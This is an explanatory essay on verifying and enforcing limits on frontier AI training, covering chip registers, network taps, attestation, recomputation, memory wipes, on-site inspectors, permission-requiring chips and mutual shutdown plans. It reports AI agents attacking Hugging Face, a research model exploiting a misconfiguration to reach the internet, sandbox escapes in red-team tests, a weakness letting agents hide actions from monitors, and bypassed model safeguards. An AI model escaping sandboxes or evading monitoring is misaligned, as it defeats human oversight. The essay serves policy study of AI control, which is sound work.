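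Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured doubling of progress. Their estimates came from informal polls and may be too high, but Narayanan had predicted such a gap in September, before METR reported. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he wrote that companies can hand over many tasks to AI without speeding up progress as much, because people still do the hard-to-specify work in between. He expects this to remain true even if AI can do every well-defined task.

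In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By that estimate, if AI made research 10% more productive, the resulting improvement in AI would add only another 1% or 2%, and the effect would fade. Naam also saw no sign of faster progress at the time. METR's result contradicts that for Anthropic, but one year of acceleration can't show whether the loop will grow or fade.

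The debate has nevertheless narrowed the disagreement. Narayanan now says that humans could lose control if AI improves itself with no people involved, and that regulating this would be better than limiting computing power. The OpenAI employee supports laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development. Enforcing such laws would require someone to check inside companies how much of the research AI is doing, and countries that distrust each other would need ways to check one another. People who reject a halt may therefore still need some of the verification work, though they would probably need access for outside evaluators more than records of where chips are.

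### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. METR or others can measure whether acceleration compounds, and researchers can test whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. One reader of Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is near named evidence that would change his mind, including AI-driven economic growth above 10% a year, AI-driven unemployment above 20%, or an AI agent that escapes and secretly copies itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly met the last condition.

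People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts people's freedom. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures are guesses, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. MIRI's position implies that when a mistake could kill everyone, a government that waits until nobody can reasonably object will act too late.

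## Can a limit on AI training be checked?

A government that accepts the case for limiting frontier AI still needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the limit. If the limit is on computing power, inspectors have to find the chips and learn what each one is computing, because even perfect monitoring of 99% of the world's chips would not show what the other 1% are computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking an international AI agreement. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. One of the eight, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, lists up to a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but they found that the proposals concentrate on chips inspectors already know about and pay less attention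 to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted the methods into six layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers think governments need at least these six to get a full picture, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

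The equipment works mainly in data centres that inspectors can enter, so a hidden site has to get past only the three layers that use people. If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations (an invented figure), all six together would miss one violation in 64, but those three would miss one in eight.

### Tracking new chips

Only a few companies handle a new AI chip before it reaches a customer. TSMC makes the processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make memory that is fast enough. Inspectors at this handful of factories could record every chip, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived at a monitored data centre. If the factories shipped 1,000,000 chips and the monitored sites received 990,000, inspectors would know that 10,000 were missing, even if they did not know where to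 look.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a chip register to work now and for some years. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the known factories. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and small losses would matter more if a small cluster were enough to break the limit.

### Finding chips already sold

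Owners have bought, resold and moved millions of chips without having to register them, so investigators have to trace them through sales records, company documents and building permits. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

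Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch has identified the sites that house 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project's plan for slow, monitored AI development needs better coverage than that. It proposes tracking 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), which would leave about 300,000 of today's chips untracked.

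Unlike tracking new chips, searching for the old ones has to be done only once if governments track all new production, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards.

Satellites can find the larger sites, because data centres turn electricity into heat and the equipment that removes it often stands outside. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling machinery, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. It would stand out in the United States, where only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites look ordinary, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show. The last column of the table gives the time a site would need, if every chip ran at full speed, to perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run.

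| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant too large for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 116 days |

Real training runs would take a few times longer, but a site far too small to identify by satellite could still exceed the treaty's limit within a year.

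The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their boundary rests on this one open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also can't rule out that larger sites, of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, could be deliberately hidden, though they think this would be difficult at the top of that range.

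It is also hard to identify AI data centres from electricity records. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, whereas most buildings use less at night. But smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. Between about 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much, so a power record at that size gives little reason for suspicion.

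People who know about a site may be better sources than satellites. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and domestic police to combine owners' mandatory reports with whistleblower tips and open-source information. Inspectors would then make short-notice visits under the treaty, known as challenge inspections, to confirm or dismiss each suspicion. Whistleblowers are less likely at smaller sites. If each employee had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a site with 500 staff would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for the year, and one with 20 staff would have an 82% chance. Those figures assume that employees act independently, and a government could lower the chance of a report considerably by picking loyal staff and threatening their families.

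### Limiting and measuring what chips do

Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the fallback when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Most of the research looks for ways to show that chips aren't training a new model, so that they can keep running existing models for customers.

One method is to restrict the network that connects the chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while in inference a typical question and answer take up only a few kilobytes. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes removing the fast network that links racks of chips. Inspectors could also cap the speed of the slower network that remains. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, a full update is a terabyte. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it, whereas an ordinary training step might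 take ten seconds.

However, developers can train with much less communication. Each rack can train its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange a compressed update with the others. One group trained a model with 72 billion weights this way, compressing its updates by a factor of 146 and exchanging them every 30 steps. If the same method worked for the trillion-weight model, every five minutes of training would be followed by an exchange of about 45 minutes, so the run would be ten times slower instead of ten thousand times slower. Nobody knows whether it would work at that scale, because the group used only 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands.

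A network limit also hinders some legitimate services, such as video generation, which sends out a lot of data. And it doesn't fully prevent post-training. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks. An owner could run those attempts on monitored chips and do the rest of the training elsewhere. Inspectors who only check whether chips are training or answering questions might therefore miss some of the work that makes models more capable.

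Another method uses sensors outside the chips to record power use and temperature without reading any data. Training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns. But developers can arrange the same training calculations to draw power in a different pattern, so a record that doesn't look like training is weak evidence if the developer expected to be measured.

Power use is more useful for estimating total computation. Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, aims to estimate the computing done by H100s from their power use with an error of at most 10%. In a data centre of 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in little more than a day. At that scale, inspectors would need much more accurate estimates or other evidence.

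### Recording network traffic

Inspectors can learn more if they record what passes through the cables. In MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya describes a design for doing so without giving them the data:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the owner's servers.
2. The taps compute a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short code that would change completely if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive the signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
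3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer that has no connection to the outside.
4. The sealed computer checks that the data fits the hash, works out what the chips were doing, and gives only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance.

The owner can't change the records afterwards, because the new data wouldn't match the old hashes. Inspectors learn, for example, that the chips were running an approved model, but not what customers asked it.

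The design assumes that neither country trusts any digital chip the other has made, even after inspecting it, since nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden function. Each side would therefore build its own taps and compare their results. Guards would watch the building, and both sides would check the wiring. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be installable by operators within weeks or months. These are targets, because nobody has built the whole system.

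Some of the parts for network taps are already on sale. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that factories mass-produce devices that split the light in optical cables, and that automated trading firms use programmable taps on very fast connections, including at the German stock exchange. But a cluster's owner might still pass information through a tapped cable by varying the timing of messages or by using parts of them that inspectors can't check. Taps that remove such signals are easier to fit on the connections leading out of a cluster than on the fast ones between its chips.

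Inspections can deter cheating without catching every attempt, because a country that wants to remain in the agreement has to escape notice each time it cheats. Cheating is unattractive when the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. If monthly checks each had a 10% chance of exposing a secret project, the project would have about an 8% chance of lasting two years. Deterrence depends on other countries punishing a cheat, and it is much weaker against a leader who thinks a secret lead in AI would make punishment irrelevant.

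### Attestation

Many recent chips support attestation, in which a protected part of the chip records what software is running and signs the record with a secret key unique to that chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that this lets a remote user get the information from the chip itself, without having to trust its operator. According to Free Times, Lucid Computing uses this technology to tell outsiders whether a particular model is running, or whether a chip is being used for training, without revealing anything else.

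An attestation proves which software the chip loaded if nobody has extracted the key and the manufacturer is honest. Cloud customers accept those conditions because their provider has little reason to attack its own hardware. Rival governments have strong reasons to attack the hardware, and they can open the machines. China might also suspect Nvidia of helping the American government forge a report, and the United States might suspect a Chinese manufacturer of the same. According to Free Times, Chinese officials rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Because of these weaknesses, the MIRI design uses attestation as only one of several layers.

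Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to test how well its verification technology withstands attack. At a government-funded research institute, the company will fit its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, while they do their normal work. The system will check where the chips are, whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute's own security team will attack it using a plan Lucid won't see beforehand, and Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

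Besides its 10% target for power, Lucid wants the system to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips and any traffic above the approved level. It reported no results against these targets when it announced the project. The company calls its design "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to fit the equipment to 100,000. The system also cannot monitor chips whose owners never declared them.

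Lucid's co-founder Kristian Rönn offers researchers some of the open questions as projects. *Lucid Computing*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, lists the questions of what an attacker with physical access to a machine could achieve and which proofs of location remain reliable on real networks. These questions are central to the method because a hostile state would have physical access to every chip on its territory.

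### Running declared work again

In recomputation, the owner of the chips declares what each one did, inspectors choose parts of that work at random, and a separate computer reruns them to see whether the results match. The check therefore does not rely on the owner's chips. Amodo Design, a British engineering firm, is developing the method so that outside auditors can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model and not training a new one.

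Inspectors can detect widespread false reporting by re-running a small random sample of the declared work. Suppose a data centre's owner declares a million segments of work and 1% of them are false. If the inspectors re-run 300 segments chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. They would therefore catch the owner about 95% of the time after re-running only 0.03% of the work. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, they would need to re-run about 3,000 for the same confidence. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so inspectors re-run a smaller share of the work at larger ones.

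How small a lie inspectors need to catch depends on the limit. In a data centre of 100,000 H100s, 1% of the computing power is 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days. With 0.1%, or 100 chips, that would take 116 days, so inspectors who took a fresh sample of 3,000 segments each month would have several chances to catch the owner in time.

The check covers only declared work. An owner who reports 99% of the computation truthfully and omits the rest would pass all 300 tests, because the sample contains nothing false. Inspectors need other evidence that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Taps can show that no unexplained data entered or left. Inspectors could also require the owner to use nearly all the chips' spare capacity for calculations whose results are easy to check.

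An honest owner can also fail a check, because computers round numbers and the same program can give slightly different results on different chips or when calculations finish in a different order. If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, a check of 300 segments would produce at least one mismatch about 26% of the time, and the owner would repeatedly come under suspicion without having cheated. Developers can now write software that gives identical results every time, and some already train models with it, which slows training by around 5% or less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* still calls for tests of how often innocent mismatches occur, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, to decide whether a mismatch was an error or a violation. Without that procedure, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a nervous government could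 accuse an honest owner after any malfunction.

The two sides must also decide who owns the computer that repeats the work. If the inspectors own it, they can read the program and see whether it trains a model, but the machine might leak secrets. If engineers limited the leak to a thousand bits a second, copying a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years, but copying a page of notes on a new training method would take half a minute. If the data centre's owner controls the computer, the owner's secrets are safer, but inspectors can't see what program it runs.

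Inspectors might be able to rule out training by limiting how much data and computation may go into each result the chips produce. A model can produce an answer from a fixed set of weights and at most a few megabytes of text, whereas a training run on a trillion words needs about a million times as much text. Each step of the run also needs the current state of the new model, which is terabytes in size. If every result can be reproduced from small inputs and the fixed weights, the chips were probably not doing large-scale training. This idea is recent, and researchers haven't yet agreed that it works.

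Cryptography offers another way round the dilemma. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. But these proofs are slow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a system that took more than eight minutes to prove the results for only 20 images, in a task much simpler than training. It recommends having an independent auditor repeat the training instead. Proofs may become practical for small random samples, in which case the MIRI design would switch to them.

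### Erasing memory

A chip used for secret training has to store the model being trained. Inspectors could interrupt the training by having the owner periodically erase all the memory in a rack and reload only approved models. They would need proof that no other data remained in memory after the erasure.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how inspectors could make sure a machine's memory has been wiped. The inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the memory, and the owner has to read them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of them has no room for anything else. The inspectors don't have to trust the chips, but they do have to know how much memory the machine has and prevent it from storing data elsewhere.

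Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes. Its first experiments, on a set of Nvidia H200 chips, were difficult because such devices hide the details of their memory from the user. Wiping a full rack reportedly took about 24 hours and may have missed more than 100 terabytes, mostly spare capacity in storage drives that ordinary software can't address. Moving the drives out of the racks might cut the time to less than an hour. A day-long wipe would be too expensive to repeat often, and in the network example above, a capped rack could send a full update in little more than a day. The method would therefore be much more useful if Amodo reached its target.

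### Inspectors inside the companies

Some supporters of a slowdown think governments could do without most of this technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and have read-only access to the companies' messages, code and records of computing jobs. AI companies already log their experiments in detail, so inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what they are for. The commentary compares this to the US and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases.

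People could also check rules that are hard to write into a device such as a network tap. For example, they could judge whether a set of training tasks is meant to make a model better at medical diagnosis or at AI research, or whether staff had let AI agents work unsupervised for too long.

Openness would expose companies' secrets to a rival country. AI Frontiers replies that companies are already poor at keeping secrets, since employees move between firms and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. That is a fair description of many companies, but openness would still give a rival everything at once, including military work and customers' private data. Governments willing to accept that loss could start inspecting almost immediately.

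It is less clear that inspectors could catch a government that was helping a company deceive them. The company owns the logs, and staff could do forbidden work in a building the inspectors didn't know about. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system designed for this case, in which a government and all its companies might cooperate to cheat. AI Frontiers relies on chip manufacturers' records, satellite images and electricity data to reveal hidden projects. Those records should work well for new chips, but they might miss about a million existing ones.

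Placing inspectors inside companies therefore seems a good way to enforce a limit on firms that governments want to restrain, but a weaker way to expose a secret state project. Inspectors might still make such a project much harder to run, because many of the people with the necessary skills work at the inspected companies and someone would notice if they left.

### Training spread over many places

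A violator could spread its chips across several places. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so one such cluster is a modest threat. But it could reach 10^22 operations, above which the treaty requires approval, in about a week. For runs of that size in small private clusters, the treaty would therefore depend largely on people reporting themselves.

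Fifty such clusters would together contain 800 chips and could reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks if they lost no speed. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but with methods that let distant racks train together, they would still finish in about five months even at a tenth of the speed. Inspectors would have no single large building to find, and each site would use about as much electricity as a small business.

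Someone would have to own the clusters, though. An organisation that bought 800 new chips would appear in the register of new production, while one that used old stock would have to buy from many sellers. Either would also have to coordinate the work over a network that intelligence agencies might be watching. These obstacles make spreading the work a better option for a government with its own secure connections than for a company or a criminal group. They also strengthen the case for tracking chips early, while most of them are still in large data centres.

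### What governments could use in December 2026

Nobody has yet shown, in a working frontier data centre, that a complete system can verify a limit against a determined attacker. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's own review of the field found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation but rated most of the work needed to deploy them as not on track, including securing the computers that repeat the work, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Nobody had begun testing a recomputation system by attacking it. Lucid's test will probably take more than another year, and *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that its own verification technology will take one to two years to develop. The United States government also considers the tools too immature for a treaty, according to Free Times.

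The field is growing. In May 2026, two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought more than 100 researchers and engineers to a workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists recomputation, sensors, zero-knowledge proofs and secure chips among the subjects.

Governments could already use several of the methods. They could have chip manufacturers report every sale, require owners to declare their chips, and use satellites to look for undeclared sites above 10 megawatts. They could send inspectors into the known data centres and close any the inspectors didn't understand. Attestation on recent Nvidia chips can add evidence about routine work that isn't very sensitive. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal and commercial objections, or a government's refusal to admit foreigners, might stop these checks before any technical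 difficulty does.

In the online discussion of the MIRI design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one contributor suggested verifying inference first and auditing finished models afterwards, until methods for verifying training are ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a crude measure, either frequent memory wipes or strict accounting for what chips compute, could probably delay training by at least a year if governments introduced it early enough. The estimate assumes current training methods, but developers would look for new ones as soon as the rules came in.

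Whether a limit can be checked depends as much on its level as on the available technology. If governments banned only training runs above 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest today, a hidden site with 100 H100s would need more than 30 years to exceed the limit, and one with 1,000 would need about three. A site that could exceed it in a few months would have to be large enough that satellites would have a good chance of finding it. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, a site that fits in a shipping container could exceed the limit in four months, and with today's methods inspectors would probably find it only if someone told them where to look.

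## Can training be stopped on command?

Once inspectors find a forbidden training run, an operator can easily stop it with a command or by cutting the power, because thousands of chips have to work in step. Keeping it stopped is harder. Chips in a large cluster fail often, so developers regularly save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone with the latest checkpoint and enough chips can resume the run almost where it stopped. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint is a few terabytes and fits on a few ordinary storage drives. Inspectors can seal or delete the copies they find but can't prove that there are no others, so a lasting stop depends mainly on controlling the chips.

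*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, treats training, post-training and inference as separate activities that authorities may need to restrict, because a ban on training comes too late for a dangerous model that already exists.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. Many jobs involving Astra or hacking models stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted its large frontier run on 28 August.

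The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

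OpenAI did not announce that it had restarted frontier training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

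In both cases OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to resume. Its own safety framework required it to slow work on Astra in August, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The pauses are good evidence that a willing developer can stop its largest runs and restart them within weeks. But OpenAI kept the chips and the weights throughout, and no outsider could have prevented it from restarting the runs.

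### The June order against Anthropic

The American government has once forced an AI company to switch off a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter, the kind that tells an exporter it needs a licence for a particular product. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law can treat giving them access as an export.

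Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with an order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

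Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private.

The order shows that a government can take a model offline within hours if one company runs it on its own servers and obeys. It is weaker evidence that a government can stop training, because as far as is publicly known, the order covered only access to two finished models. Such an order also could not have recalled a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

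Some members of Congress want a law written specifically for AI shutdowns. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu criticised the Commerce Department for awkwardly falling back on an export law. His July bill would require companies to report incidents and plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would create an emergency shutdown power and put a new under-secretary of commerce in charge of enforcement. Mowshowitz warned in *AI #179 Part 2* that if that official did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state rules.

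### Closing data centres under inspection

Officials could cut the power and post inspectors within hours at a site they already know about. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, finding the chips and moving them into inspected facilities would take most of the time. The main drawback is that customers would lose whatever the chips were doing for them.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the American government order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government might enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power for inference.

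Someone would then have to check that the chips were not training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three possible ways to be confident of this with today's algorithms. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of all the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeat enough of the declared work to ensure that less than 0.01% of the chips' output could be hidden data. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

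A closed data centre can also reopen. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, allowing for communication delays between the chips. Other countries would have that long to respond, or less if the site already held a partly trained model.

### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could be built to stop unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Each chip would have its own identity and a key that could check an authority's signatures but not forge them. At intervals, the chip would send the authority a fresh random number, and the authority would sign that number together with the chip's identity and an expiry time. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old message. If no new valid message arrived before the last one expired, the chip would stop.

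The expiry time determines how fast the switch works. If each message lasts a day, a chip can keep running for up to a day after the authority stops signing. Cutting the expiry time to an hour shortens the delay to an hour, but an hour-long breakdown at the authority would then shut down every hospital or bank that relied on the chips.

The messages need hardly any computing power. The expensive part is designing the check into the chip and protecting it from an owner who can open the machine. A software update could add a similar check to chips already sold, but the owner might be able to remove it, so a secure version would spread only as new chips replaced old ones over several years. A halting plan summarised by Clark includes checking that factories can build such controls into chips.

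An attacker who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running. A government that held the key could use it to threaten another country's economy, which is what worries China. According to Free Times, China cites its 2025 dispute with Nvidia over remotely disabled chips as a reason to distrust Western verification technology. The June order probably did little to reassure China, since it cut foreigners off from two models in a single evening. China is unlikely to accept an American off switch unless it holds an equally effective one over American chips.

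### Each side holding the other's switch

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the United States and China each shut down the other's AI chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country caught the other breaking the agreement, it would withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

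In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so about 99% of it would be new by 2033 and could go straight to host countries such as Mongolia. But each country would have to build its most valuable industry where a rival could destroy it, and trust the host to keep the power on.

### Forethought's objection

The same growth in computing power makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, compares the extra chips to dry tinder stored next to a fire. According to the AI Futures Project, ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less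 than a day in 2040.

The figures depend heavily on how much extra chips speed up research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes a smaller effect, where quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. The table applies both assumptions to the same growth.

| Year the agreement breaks down | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion, AI Futures Project's estimate | Length with Gan's assumption |
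|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Even under Gan's assumption, governments in 2040 would have to notice a violation and act on it within hours or a few days. They might have even less time, because a violator could also apply all the forbidden algorithms at once.

Forethought doubts that the switch would work that quickly. A violator might use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. It could disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips beforehand, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy the model weights elsewhere before the data centres were bombed. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for such holes and banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. The arrangement becomes harder with more than two powers. If only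 China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Forethought's greatest worry is that leaders would choose not to use the switch. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it would protect the violator, because an attack is the means of enforcement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and would lose its own factories and robots too. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. The American government removed export controls on Nvidia's chips after the company lobbied for it, and the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far stronger.

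Continue messages partly solve this problem, since a country that suspects cheating can stop the other's chips by doing nothing. But its own chips would stop too, so the economic loss would still discourage it, and withholding messages wouldn't work if the violator had already disabled the mechanism. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable and mistakes much worse. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 10% chance of one within ten years, and one false alarm could destroy most of both economies.

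Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If this proved unsafe, countries could add chips later, but they would be reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The case for Plan A is that making models bigger is a safer way to improve AI than making their designs more efficient. A large model can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient designs may reason in internal numbers that people can't follow. New software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Forethought says it isn't sure which approach is safer.

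How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without any agreement. If an ordinary race would almost certainly cause extinction, a faster race after a failed agreement adds little risk. But if the risk was 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### How much warning a government needs

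Gan models how long a pause between two rivals can last if computing power keeps growing. With more chips, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up, but after two years of pausing it would need fewer than six. Once catching up takes less than about seven months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

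With these numbers, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and monitoring at half the price extends it to 31.8. All three are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. The inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes that each government knows what cooperation is worth to it, so the direction of the effect matters more than the number of months.

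A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models a single company that pauses for a year while its stock of chips keeps growing. An early pause reduces total risk, because the company holds a fairly harmless AI model while it waits and learns more about safety before it builds dangerous ones. A pause that starts more than 12.8 months into the period of rapid progress increases total risk, because the company holds a more dangerous model while it waits.

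Countries could preserve the warning time by writing it into the agreement. *AI breakout time* proposes this, following the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment so that it would need about a year to make enough uranium for a bomb. The essay argues that the deal collapsed for political reasons largely unrelated to this design. For AI, if other countries needed three months to notice and respond, a country would have to keep fewer than about 33,000 H100s capable of training together, since that many could complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time, allowing for delays between the chips. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so countries could keep most of them only if the chips could not be used for training.

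### Replacing the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to stop training in a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training requires a chip to calculate how each weight should change and then store the new value. An inference-only chip would lack some of the operations needed for training, and might run only models that had passed safety tests.

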